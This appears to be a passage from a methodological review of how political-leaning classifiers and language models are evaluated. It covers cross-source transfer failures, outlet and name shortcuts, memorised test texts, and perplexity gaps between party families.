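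| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the encyclopedias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Encyclopedias | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Classifiers had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92 when tested on the source they were trained on, but mostly close to 0.5 when tested on a different one. The only partial exception was classifiers trained on Congress and tested on the two websites, which Yan and colleagues attributed to new three-word phrases typically appearing in Congress about two days before they appeared on the websites. A method designed to adapt classifiers to new kinds of text raised that result only to 0.69.

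Poor transfer could mean that the classifier had learned peculiarities of its training texts instead of an idea of "liberal" that all the sources share. To check this, Yan and colleagues trained on a mixture of speeches from Congress and articles from the websites, and tested on the remaining articles. If the labels had the same meaning in both sources, adding the speeches should have helped, or at least done no harm. It never helped, and it made the classifier worse once the training set included at least 10% of the labelled articles. Limiting the classifier to phrases common in both sources lowered its performance further.

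Yan and colleagues conclude that writing for Salon instead of Townhall is a different property from speaking as a Democrat instead of a Republican. Their experiment supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because a simple classifier has to give each phrase one weight, and a phrase that marks a Democrat in a floor speech may be neutral in a column, even if the speaker and the columnist are liberals in the same sense. Some of the 0.92 may also come from recognising the website's habits and not its politics. Both explanations, however, lead to the same failure when the classifier is used on new texts.

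Yan and colleagues used classifiers trained on each of the three datasets to rank the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative, based on what they had added to articles about American politics. The three rankings had almost no correlation with one another. The classifier trained on Congress ranked one administrator as the most liberal, while the classifier trained on the websites ranked the same person 282nd and the one trained on the encyclopedias ranked them 487th. Nobody knew the administrators' real views, so the test cannot show which ranking was best, but with so little agreement among the three, at most one could have been accurate.

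Even within Congress, a party label is a crude measure of ideology. *The Congressional Classification Challenge Domain Specificity and Partisan Intensity* found that predicting a legislator's party from text was easy, but that the same scores were a poor guide to who was more liberal or more conservative within each party. A benchmark that scores models on naming the party would not detect this weakness.

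### Whether newer models remove the problem

The classifiers in the older studies learned which words go with which side mainly from their labelled training data. Newer models are trained on vast amounts of text before they are adapted to a particular task, so they might classify unfamiliar writers more accurately. Volf and Simko tested nine existing classifiers of this newer type on their twelve datasets. One classifier scored an F1 of 99 on the collection of GPT-4 statements its training data came from, but 43 on left- and right-leaning news articles.

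A classifier that gives the same answer to every text gets an average F1 of 33 with two equally common classes and 17 with three. The score of 43 is therefore not much better than a constant answer would get. The other classifier trained on GPT-4 statements, whose score fell from 82 to 17, probably gave nearly all the articles the same label.

Memorisation also explains little of the score of 99. When Volf and Simko trained their own models on part of the same collection and tested them on the rest, those models also scored about 99. The liberal and conservative statements that GPT-4 writes to order are very easy to tell apart. They are even more clearly partisan than statements by politicians, which may already be clearer than those of ordinary citizens.

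Volf and Simko then ran a source-held-out test, which uses texts from outlets, authors or datasets that were absent from training. Using ten of the datasets, they trained a model on nine at a time and tested it on the tenth. A model that its makers had already specialised in political news averaged 85 on familiar datasets and 64 on the one left out. A larger general model averaged 75 and 66. Training on varied sources narrowed the drop, although for the larger model this was partly because it did worse on familiar texts. The larger model's scores on the left-out datasets ranged from 96 for one set of GPT-4 statements to 42 for a set of short news texts.

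A held-out dataset must also contain texts that are not in the training data. Two of the twelve collections shared 5,132 articles, which was 80% of the smaller one and 66% of the larger. Each also shared thousands of articles with a third collection. Volf and Simko therefore left these two out of their own test. The strongest existing classifier, which was trained on the third collection, scored 75 on one of the overlapping datasets but 54 on a large news dataset outside this group. The duplicates may explain part of that difference.

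Removing texts that aren't about politics proved difficult too. In the collection where only a third of articles had counted as political, Volf and Simko tried to avoid losing political articles by discarding only those their filter classed as non-political with confidence above 0.99. The filter's confidence is that high for about 90% of texts, whether or not it is right, so the threshold does little to protect political articles. Any sports report that remains carries its outlet's political label, which a classifier can predict only from clues other than political opinion.

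The larger difficulty is that none of the twelve datasets is a sample of ordinary citizens' writing. Seven are news collections, and the others are party platforms, descriptions of political podcasts, tweets by members of the two parties, and two sets of GPT-4 statements. Even a perfect result on every held-out dataset would not show how the model handles text written by ordinary citizens.

The same gap appears in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026), in which Schneider, Steuber and colleagues trained models on speeches in the German parliament and on parties' answers to an official voting guide. They hope, among other things, to help parties understand what their constituents want. To make the training texts sound less like parliament, they had a language model rewrite each one in several voices, including those of a child, a teenager and a social media user. The rewriting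 varies the style but keeps the politicians' subjects and arguments.

For their social media test, Schneider and colleagues collected 535,200 political tweets, all by 597 members of the German parliament. They call this test out-of-domain, which is true of the kind of text but not the kind of author. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% on shorter tweets and above 80% on tweets of 50 words or more. They cite the fall from 90% to 65% that Cohen and Ruths reported, but their own test includes no ordinary users, so it cannot show whether that fall happens again.

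*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* uses texts from people closer to the target population. The researchers gave the texts to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and asked whether each author was closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. Neither model was trained for the task, so there was no narrow set of training texts to bias the results. One set of texts came from Debate.org, a debating website where 3,511 users had named one of the two parties in their profiles. For the other, the researchers sampled 1,000 users from each of two partisan communities on Reddit, keeping only people whose comments there had earned approval on average. They then collected only what these people had written outside those two communities.

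GPT-4o classified single texts with an F1 of 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for guessing. To classify a person, the researchers took a majority vote over the texts where the model reported the highest confidence. The table shows the results by subject.

| GPT-4o, F1 per user | Political conversation | General conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Reddit | 0.83 | 0.80 |

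General conversation thus contains more information about people's politics than the older studies suggest. "General" here means every category except politics, though some of the included categories are closely related to politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o reached 0.74 from debates about religion and did worse on sport, music and films. But the results remained strong after the researchers used further classifiers to remove texts with possible political content. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better.

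These figures still describe people who had revealed their political alignment, and the researchers say that their users are more willing than average to reveal or signal it. The Debate.org group makes up about 8% of the 42,906 debaters in the original collection. On both sites, inference also tended to work better in categories that shared more users with the political discussions. The researchers suggest that politically active people use the same vocabulary when they discuss other subjects. If so, the alignment of a Reddit user who talks about cars and never visits a political community will be harder to infer than the 0.80 implies, and the study has no such users to test this on.

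A test on ordinary users needs people who were selected for reasons other than their politics and then asked about their politics. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) reused a 2018 survey in which participants, most of them outside the United States, had reported their political orientation and given their Twitter names. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, only the usernames of 1,384 participants and let the models look up the accounts. They describe the models' accuracy across age, sex, social status and politics as reasonable. But for politics, the models could answer only "liberal" or "conservative", so neither answer was correct for a moderate.

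Polling with language models has a similar limit. *PoSSUM* (2025) presents a method for estimating public opinion from social media users' profiles and posts. The method underestimated support for third parties and relied partly on stereotypes about who votes for whom. Stereotypes work best for typical supporters of the two large parties, who are also the people free labels capture most easily.

Few of these studies address whether the choice of speakers changes a party gap as well as the overall score. Cohen and Ruths did not report accuracy separately for Republicans and Democrats. In addition to studying survey participants, Alizadeh and colleagues created 48 artificial accounts with 30 tweets each, 27 of which escaped suspension. The models showed some political bias on these sparse accounts, apparently because they relied on names and profile pictures. The bias largely disappeared among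 the survey participants, who had been more active. With only 27 accounts this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can show party bias on people who post little, as most citizens do, even if it treats the parties alike among people who post a lot.

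## Clues that reveal the label without the argument

Details other than names and profile pictures can also reveal a writer's politics. A news article may include a byline, a web address or the outlet's usual closing line, and a politician's post may include a campaign hashtag. If such a detail always appears with the same label in a dataset, a model can give the right answer without following the argument.

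Whether using the outlet's name counts as an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. A news aggregator always has the name, so a classifier built for it may as well use it. In a test of whether a model can recognise a conservative argument, the name is an artifact, and the score will not show how well the model would do on a bus driver's post, which has no outlet.

Labeling texts by their outlet or party makes these clues especially strong. When every article from an outlet has the same label, a model has to learn only one label per outlet. Checking the labels for mistakes does not reveal this shortcut, because it works best when the outlet's rating fits nearly all of its articles.

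### Recognising the outlet

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. AllSides had labelled each article as left, centre or right, and these labels differed from the outlet's rating in only about 3% of cases. The researchers suspected that a model would learn each outlet's style instead of its politics, so they removed author and outlet names from the texts.

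They then trained models on two versions of the data and tested both on the same 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The first version had no training articles from those outlets. For the second, which imitates the usual random split, they added the outlets' remaining 5,470 articles to the pool for training and validation. The table shows accuracy for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and for BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018.

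| Model | Random split | Held-out outlets |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Always the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

BERT scored 43 points lower when the outlets were missing from its training data, and both models did worse than always giving the same answer. The random split also had about 17% more training articles, but that difference is far too small to explain the drop.

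In a side experiment, Baly and colleagues trained BERT to name each article's outlet. It was right for 80% of articles, with 73 outlets to choose from and the names removed. A model that did this and then answered with the outlet's usual label would be right for about 0.80 × 0.97, or 78%, of articles, plus some of the rest by chance. The two experiments used different test articles, so the comparison is rough, but recognising outlets could account for BERT's whole score on the random split.

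Baly and colleagues also tried to train the model not to rely on the shortcut. They trained BERT on sets of three articles to place two articles with the same leaning from different outlets closer together than two with different leanings from the same outlet. Accuracy on held-out outlets rose to 51%. It reached 72% when they added the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers, but the biographies alone gave 63%, so much of the improvement came from information about the outlet's readers. The test included only 12 outlets, so classifying all of one outlet's articles correctly rather than incorrectly changes the score by more than eight points.

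### Famous outlets and little-known channels

BERT had to learn each outlet's leaning from labelled articles. Newer models have already been trained on a lot of text about Fox News and CNN, so an outlet's name alone may be enough for them to predict the label. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, which classified items as liberal, neutral or conservative. Two of its three datasets contain news articles, with labels from AllSides and from Ad Fontes, another organisation that has experts rate articles. The third contains political YouTube videos, with labels estimated from the politics of the Twitter users who shared them. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy without any labelled examples in the prompt.

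| Information given | AllSides | Ad Fontes | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| Source name | 88% | 80% | 63% |
| Title and source name | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Title, source name and description | 72% | 86% | 71% |

On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o scored 38 points higher when given the outlet's name than when given the title, and adding the title to the name lowered its score by 14 points. More information about an article should not make its politics harder to judge, so the labels in this test probably follow the outlet so closely that anything else is a distraction.

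The source name helped much less on YouTube. With 12 labelled examples in the prompt, adding the name to the title raised accuracy by 32 points on AllSides, 13 on Ad Fontes and 5 on YouTube. Haroon and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had no information about many of the smaller channels. The three datasets were also labelled differently, but a comparison within YouTube is consistent with this explanation. Adding the channel's name raised accuracy from 54% to 70% on liberal political videos from established news channels, but changed few answers on political videos from influencers and commentators.

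A channel's name can also mislead a model. GPT-4o classified a Fox News video about the yule log tradition as neutral without the channel's name, but as conservative with it. Haroon and colleagues found 21 test videos that came from conservative sources but were themselves labeled liberal or neutral. GPT-4o classified about 45% of them correctly from the title alone, but none when it had the channel name, with or without the title. Errors on these 21 videos have little effect on an average over 1,000.

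Recognising a text's source can create a population-specific artifact when one side's outlets are better known. Suppose a model is right for 90% of texts whose source it recognises and 65% of the others. If it recognises the source of 80% of one side's texts and 20% of the other side's, its accuracy is 85% for the first side and 70% for the second. The model classifies both sides' arguments equally well, so the 15-point gap reflects how well known the outlets are.

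The names of parties and politicians affect models in a similar way. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated with language models an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. The models' judgements changed with the party named as the source. Human coders had shown this bias only for extreme parties, but the models also showed it for other parties.

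*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a politician's name by holding the text constant. The study had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, react to 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties in the role of invented people with various values. Each post appeared once without an author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who wrote it. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), adding the name of Pedro Sánchez or Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered the average reaction by 0.10, while adding that of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19.

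### Texts the model has seen before

Even when a text contains no names, a model may be able to recall the speaker's party instead of inferring it from the argument, if it memorised the speech and its speaker during training. Famous politicians' words appear in official records, news reports and many quotations, while a citizen's reply to a friend may not be in any training data. This presence of test texts in the training data, called leakage, can therefore raise a model's score on politicians' texts without changing its score on citizens' texts.

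*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) tested for leakage in 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. Given the first half of each description and asked for the rest, GPT-4o reproduced 344 exactly. When told to ignore anything it had learned from after the bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330. In the same test on 10,000 financial headlines, it reproduced only 60.

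The 3.4% for bills probably underestimates leakage, since a model can benefit from a text it cannot recite. But some bill descriptions are so formulaic that a model might complete them without having seen them, which would inflate the figure. Ludwig and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict whether each bill had passed, and it was right for 91.2% of bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate. They attribute this accuracy to leakage, but it is weak evidence because predicting failure every time would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%, as only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate.

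Models also hold more information about prominent people. Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b about the three Spanish leaders and two invented politicians. It recognised the leaders and named their parties every time, and never recognised the invented names. It would presumably not recognise most citizens' names either. But training data can still include citizens' texts. Debate.org and Reddit are public websites, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the conversations used in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*.

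None of these studies measured leakage separately for politicians and ordinary citizens, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even a moderate difference would noticeably affect accuracy. For example, if a model classifies 95% of memorised texts and 70% of others correctly, and has memorised 20% of politicians' texts but 1% of citizens', its accuracy is 75% for politicians and about 70% for citizens.

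Ludwig and colleagues show that leakage biases a score only if the test texts are more likely to be in the training data than texts in the target population, and the model performs differently on texts it was trained on. A random sample from a complete archive of speeches therefore gives an unbiased estimate for that archive, even if the model has memorised some of the speeches. The same score would overestimate performance on next year's speeches, which no existing model can have memorised.

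### Statements written by language models

Researchers can avoid using famous authors by having a language model write the test statements. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) uses left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics to test reward models, which score possible answers while a chatbot is being trained. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the statements, 50 pairs at a time, and published the resulting 13,855 pairs as TwinViews-13k. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less regulation to promote innovation and growth.

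Matching the topics prevents a model from guessing the side from the subject, but style is harder to control. According to the paper's main text, the instructions asked for statements as similar as possible in style and length, but the prompt printed in the appendix contains no such request.

Fulay and colleagues checked the statements in several ways. Two of them read random samples and found no apolitical or mislabeled statements. They also had Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, classify every statement. On average, it gave "liberal" a probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and "conservative" a probability of 0.65 for right-leaning ones. The few clear mismatches were mostly statements that expressed one side's view in the other side's style. These checks support the labels, but a model that relied on style would also pass most of them.

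Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained to prefer true statements over false ones usually scored left-leaning statements higher. To see whether wording could explain this, they trained simple classifiers on sequences of up to three words from the same true and false statements. Wording seemed a likely explanation for only one of the four training sets. Because these classifiers learned to separate true from false, they cannot show whether wording reveals which statements in TwinViews lean left or right. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out a systematic bias in style.

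If TwinViews contains such a clue, datasets derived from it can inherit the clue. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) extracted the dataset PublicViews from TwinViews to study political bias in news articles written by seven models.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to place political posts on a scale from left to right. In validation tests, the model was 98% accurate on TwinViews and 84.5% accurate on statements derived from a Pew survey of Harris and Trump supporters. At first, these two figures look like evidence of a clue that reveals the label.

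The 13.5-point difference could arise because Llama recognises how GPT-3.5 writes for each side, or because the TwinViews statements are clearer. GPT-3.5 was asked for left- and right-leaning statements and produced plain examples of each, whereas a survey of values can include views that many supporters of both candidates share. The study describes each check in one sentence and does not report how many Pew statements there were, how the researchers labelled them, or whether Llama saw the TwinViews statements one at a time or in pairs. Seeing them in pairs would make the task easier. If there were only 50 Pew statements, the standard error would be about five points.

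To test this directly, people could rewrite some of the TwinViews statements, keeping each position but changing the wording. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the original result depended on style. Even without an artifact, 98% accuracy on TwinViews would be weak evidence of accuracy on Facebook, because TwinViews has no statements from the middle, and Llama placed a large share of Facebook's political posts between 40 and 60 on its 100-point scale.

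### Four tests for clues

The cheapest test uses a classifier that receives only surface features.

1. Choose features that carry no argument, such as punctuation, capital letters, links, hashtags or the source's name.
2. Train a simple classifier on these features, with the same labels and the same division into training and test texts as in the main evaluation.
3. Compare its score with that of a constant answer and with that of the full model.

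Haroon and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the label from such clues. On AllSides it scored 69% from the source's name alone and 43% from the title alone. This kind of test can detect only the clues that researchers think to include. A search for outlet names in Baly and colleagues' cleaned articles would have found little, yet BERT could still tell the outlets apart. Word-based features are also hard to interpret, because a phrase such as "taxpayer money" is both a habit of one side and part of its argument. A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether the model being evaluated uses it. To find out, a researcher can compare that model's accuracy on texts where the clue points to the right label with its accuracy on texts where the clue points to the wrong one.

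Masking removes the clues that a researcher can name.

1. List the names of people, parties and outlets, along with account names and slogans.
2. Replace them with neutral placeholders.
3. Count the placeholders in each party's texts.
4. Ask people or a model to guess the author of the masked texts.
5. Run the evaluation again and compare the scores.

Yeste and colleagues masked mentions of the three leaders, their parties, other accounts and campaign hashtags, but many posts still revealed whether the writer was in government or opposition. Sánchez, as prime minister, speaks for the government, and his rivals attack it. A keyword search found such signs in 31% of his posts, 60% of Feijóo's and 59% of Abascal's, and missed many more. The placeholder for a party leader was also a clue. It appeared in 5% of Sánchez's usable posts, 23% of Feijóo's and 25% of Abascal's, because Feijóo and Abascal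 so often wrote about Sánchez. By these counts, 86% of posts with that placeholder came from an opposition leader, compared with 55% of all posts.

Masking can also remove information needed to understand a text. Yeste and colleagues kept the names of other politicians because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have meant little without them. A lower score after masking may therefore reflect lost meaning. The score may also stay the same because the model has memorised the texts and recognises them without the names. Swapping names, as they did in their main experiment, keeps the rest of the text intact and directly measures how much a name changes the model's answer, though some combinations are implausible, such as an opposition leader announcing government spending.

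A source-held-out test targets clues that nobody has listed.

1. Remove duplicates.
2. Assign each outlet or author entirely to the training texts or entirely to the test texts.
3. Train a second model on a random split, and test both on the same texts, as Baly and colleagues did.
4. Report the results for each held-out source as well as the average.

Testing on held-out outlets works well for a model like BERT, which learned the outlets from the training articles. It is much weaker for GPT-4o, which can recognise Fox News without any training articles from the researcher. Asking the model for each outlet's leaning from its name alone shows which outlets are familiar. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), models returned −1 for outlets they could not classify, and a researcher could report accuracy separately for those. Held-out outlets may still share slogans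 with outlets in the training data. Accuracy may also drop because labels change meaning between sources, as Yan and colleagues found, rather than because the model relied on outlet clues.

The remaining test uses texts written after the model's training data ends, which the model cannot have memorised.

1. Choose a model with fixed, published weights.
2. Collect texts that appeared after the weights were published.
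3. Match them with older texts by source, topic and length.
4. Compare the scores for each party or type of speaker separately.

When choosing test texts that a model has not seen, its publication date is a safer cutoff than the training cutoff its maker states. Ludwig and colleagues cite work that questions the stated cutoffs of closed models, whose makers may also update them without notice. But newer texts can still reveal their source through style, as a new Fox News article will still resemble earlier ones. Politicians also repeat old speeches, so a new text may contain passages the model has memorised.

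A lower score on new texts can also mean that politics has changed. In the study by Yeste and colleagues, the simulated left, centre and right ranked the three leaders in the same order as Spanish poll respondents did in every monthly survey up to June 2024, the model's stated cutoff. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents. A researcher could separate memory from outdated knowledge by comparing published and unpublished texts from the same months before the cutoff, such as a politician's speeches and her private letters to constituents. The model would be equally familiar with the events in both, but could have memorised only the speeches.

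## Text length, topic and base rates behind party gaps

Even after every name and slogan is masked, texts from different parties still differ in length and topic. Either difference can produce a party gap, and so can real differences in how the groups behave. Lerner and Yvon found that language models predict the texts of far-right parties less well than those of social democrats, and they corrected for text length. Their results show what remains of the gap after that correction, but many other explanations are still open.

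### Why longer texts look easier

A model needs −log₂ P bits to encode a text to which it assigns probability P. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so a perplexity of 16 means an average of four bits per token, equivalent to picking from 16 equally likely tokens at each step.

Model families split text into tokens in different ways, which makes their perplexities impossible to compare. Bits per character avoids this:

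bits per character = −(log₂ P) / C

Here C is the number of characters in the text. The measure still depends on spelling. For example, "putsch" has six letters in German, while the Czech "puč" has three. For texts that exist in many languages, Lerner and Yvon therefore also divided the bits by the length of the English version.

The choice of measure changes how large a gap looks. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, speeches by members of the European Parliament who belong to no group have a perplexity of 17.2, compared with 14.2 for speeches by the Socialists and Democrats, a difference of 21%. In bits per character, the figures are 1.05 and 0.97, a difference of 8%.

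Dividing a text's total bits by its length does not remove the effect of length. The opening words tend to take the most bits per character, because the model has little or no earlier text to predict them from. Suppose the first 100 characters take 1.5 bits each and all later ones take 0.9. A text of 200 characters then averages 1.20 bits per character, and a text of 1,000 characters averages 0.96. A party that gives long speeches would therefore look more predictable than one that makes short interjections, whatever their topics. Lerner and Yvon found that longer texts had fewer bits per character in every model and language they tested, in both datasets where they checked. The parties' texts also differed greatly in length, so a plain comparison would have included a composition effect of the kind Kitagawa's formula isolates.

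### Matching the lengths

The two datasets are Manifesto, which holds party programmes split into sentences, and ParlaMint, which holds speeches from national parliaments. Lerner and Yvon used programmes from 2018 onwards and speeches from 2022 onwards. Their remedy was stratification, which means dividing texts into classes and comparing groups within the same classes. Within each language they proceeded as follows:

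1. Leave out parties with fewer than 100 texts.
2. Sort the texts into 100 length bands that widen as texts get longer. If lengths ran from 10 to 10,000 characters, the upper limit of each band would be about 7% above its lower limit.
3. Find the smallest number of texts that any party has in each band. These minimum counts are the target mix.
4. Give each party the largest multiple of the target mix that it can supply in every band, and draw that many of its texts at random.

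An invented example with three bands shows the effect.

| Party | Texts available, short / medium / long | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 / 300 / 100 | 100 / 200 / 100 |
| B | 100 / 200 / 300 | 100 / 200 / 100 |
| C | 300 / 500 / 250 | 250 / 500 / 250 |

The minimum counts are 100 short, 200 medium and 100 long texts. Parties A and B have enough texts to supply these counts once, and party C has enough to supply them two and a half times. After matching, a quarter of each party's texts are short, half are medium and a quarter are long. Party A loses half of its texts, including most of the short ones. If one party had no long texts, the other parties would lose all of theirs. The comparison therefore covers only lengths that all parties share, and it no longer reflects the mix of lengths that any party produces.

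Matching can also leave very little data. The Icelandic and Ukrainian programmes kept only 63 sentences per party.

### Which parties the models predict best

After matching, Lerner and Yvon used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all texts by score and checks whether the parties' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The differences were significant at the 1% level in most languages. The languages where they were often not significant had few texts left after matching, so those results are not evidence of equal treatment. The test also overstates the significance of the differences because it assumes independent texts, while sentences from one programme share a drafting committee and much the same style.

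To compare across countries, Lerner and Yvon grouped parties into five families and ranked the families within each of ten languages by how well a model predicted them. The worst-predicted family gets 0 points and the best-predicted gets 4, and a family's score is its average over the languages. If a model predicted no family consistently better than the others, every family would score about 2.0. The table shows the scores for the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and the range over all ten models. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

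| Party family | Llama-3.1-70B, base | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 1.5–2.2 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.4–0.8 |

The nationalist family's average of 0.4 over ten languages is a total of four points, so the family must have come last in at least six of them. If the rankings were random, an average over ten languages would typically differ from 2.0 by about 0.45. The nationalist score differs by more than three times that amount, and the social democratic score by almost three times. The other three scores for this model are compatible with chance.

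The ten models provide fewer than ten independent confirmations because they are five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, come from three model families, and all scored the same texts. Ranks also discard the size of the differences, so a party family that came last by a tiny margin in every language would score 0.

Results for Portugal, where Lerner and Yvon had plenty of text from nine parties, show roughly how large the gaps are. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, an average sentence from a programme of the far-right party Chega took 141 bits to encode, compared with 117 for the centre-left Socialist Party. Chega's programmes were the hardest to predict for all ten models. Among parliamentary speeches, however, those of Livre, a small green-left party, were slightly harder to predict than Chega's for seven of the ten. The easiest speeches came from the Socialists for six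 models and from the Communists for the other four. The Communists are far from the centre, so the predictability of their speeches fits poorly with the idea that models simply handle mainstream parties better.

The pattern in the European Parliament is different again. For this part, Lerner and Yvon used 23,386 sentences from debates in 2011, each in 21 languages. They had built the dataset for an earlier study of machine translation, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), in which five instruction-tuned models translated every sentence in all 420 directions. They scored the translations automatically with BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and COMET, a model trained to estimate translation quality. They again turned the scores into ranks, this time from 0 to 7, so that equal treatment gives 3.5. The table shows the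 results for Llama-3.1-70B, ordered roughly from the political left to the right.

| Group | Perplexity, base model | Rank score, BLEU | Rank score, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 19.7 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 17.7 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens | 21.0 | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 20.6 | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 17.8 | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 21.6 | 3.33 | 4.32 |
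| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 17.9 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 21.7 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large centre-left and centre-right groups have the lowest perplexity, while Greens and liberals have higher perplexity than the radical left. Perplexity therefore does not rise or fall steadily from left to right. It does not consistently follow party size either, because Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group and one of the smallest in that parliament, has almost the same perplexity as the two large groups.

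Lerner and Yvon matched lengths for the programmes and national speeches but report no such matching for this dataset, so part of the gap may still come from sentence length. Each speaker also used only one of the 21 languages, so professional translators produced about 95% of the text that the models scored, and they may have smoothed out some of the differences between speakers.

### What the link to translation shows

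Lerner and Yvon computed the rank correlation between perplexity and translation quality across the eight groups, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. When the models saw the source sentence first, as they do in translation, the correlation ranged from −0.52 to −0.83 with BLEU and from −0.64 to −0.95 with COMET. Without the source sentence, it was weaker, ranging from −0.26 to −0.74 with BLEU and from −0.43 to −0.88 with COMET. With only eight groups, a correlation must have an absolute value of about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the Qwen3 models reach that without the source sentence.

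Some of the correlation between perplexity and BLEU is almost automatic. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and a model rarely produces a sentence to which it gives a low probability. A sentence full of rare words would also raise perplexity and lower translation quality, whoever spoke it. The correlation therefore supports using perplexity as a warning sign that needs no human translations, but it does little to explain why some groups do worse.

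The differences in translation quality between parties are also smaller than they appear from the rank scores. When Llama-3.1-70B translated into English, the average BLEU score was 41.6 for the Socialists and Democrats and 39.8 for the radical left, a gap of less than two points. Scores varied far more by source language, with 48.7 for translations from Spanish and 33.2 for those from Lithuanian.

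### Hard texts or a poor model

Lerner and Yvon conclude from the unequal perplexity that the models are unfair to some parties, but some texts are harder to predict than others for any reader. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses a standard identity that separates the two things:

average bits = H + KL

H is the entropy of the texts, the lowest average loss any model could reach on them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, so it is the only part that reflects a shortcoming of the model.

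Suppose the European People's Party's speeches have an entropy of 0.90 bits per character and those of members without a group 0.97, and that a model uses 0.05 bits per character more than the entropy on each. The model would score 0.95 and 1.02. The Llama-3.1-70B base model has these same scores for the two groups, yet in this example the model fits both equally well. It would still be unfair by a criterion of equal perplexity, which it could meet only by fitting the second group better than the first.

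*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), which Lerner and Yvon cite, proposes a different criterion. Earlier work on generative models mostly checked whether groups appeared in the output in the right proportions. The new criterion compares how far the model's distribution is from the real one within each group, using a class of measures that includes KL divergence. This would answer the objection about entropy, but researchers cannot compute KL divergence directly for a party's speeches because nobody knows their true entropy.

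Comparing two models on the same texts removes part of the problem. H depends only on the texts, so it cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Lerner and Yvon's published figures allow this comparison for the base versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the European Parliament, the larger model used 0.11 or 0.12 fewer bits per character than the smaller one for each of the eight groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups stayed at 0.08. This result would be expected if the gap came from the texts themselves. It would also occur if both models had learned from data with the same omissions, so the comparison does not rule out the models as a cause.

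The result differs in the Portuguese parliament, where the larger model saved 94 bits per speech over the smaller one for the Socialists, 87 for the centre-right Social Democrats and between 77 and 83 for each of the seven smaller parties. The two parties with the largest savings have dominated Portuguese politics and also have the most text about them for a model to learn from. The gap between Chega and the Socialists is 71 bits in the larger model, of which 60 were already present in the smaller one. So a modest part of this gap probably comes from what the models learned, and the origin of the rest is unknown.

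### Topic, register and leaked texts

Topic is the most obvious remaining explanation for the party gaps. A party that talks about fishing quotas will use rarer words than one that talks about growth and jobs. In their translation study, Lerner and Yvon tested this with an analysis of variance, which estimates the effects of several factors on a score together. They used each speaker's parliamentary committee as a stand-in for topic. With committee included, party still had a significant effect on COMET scores in at least 405 of the 420 language pairs for every model. For BLEU scores, the count was between 255 and 331.

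A speaker's committee is a poor guide to what they are talking about. The sample sentence that opens the paper, "In Europe, we have freedom of the press", comes from a member of the transport committee. Because committee is such a rough proxy for topic, part of the topic's influence remains in the estimate for party. The analysis also found that party and topic interacted in most language pairs, so the party gap was larger on some subjects than on others and may have reversed on a few, which a single party effect does not show.

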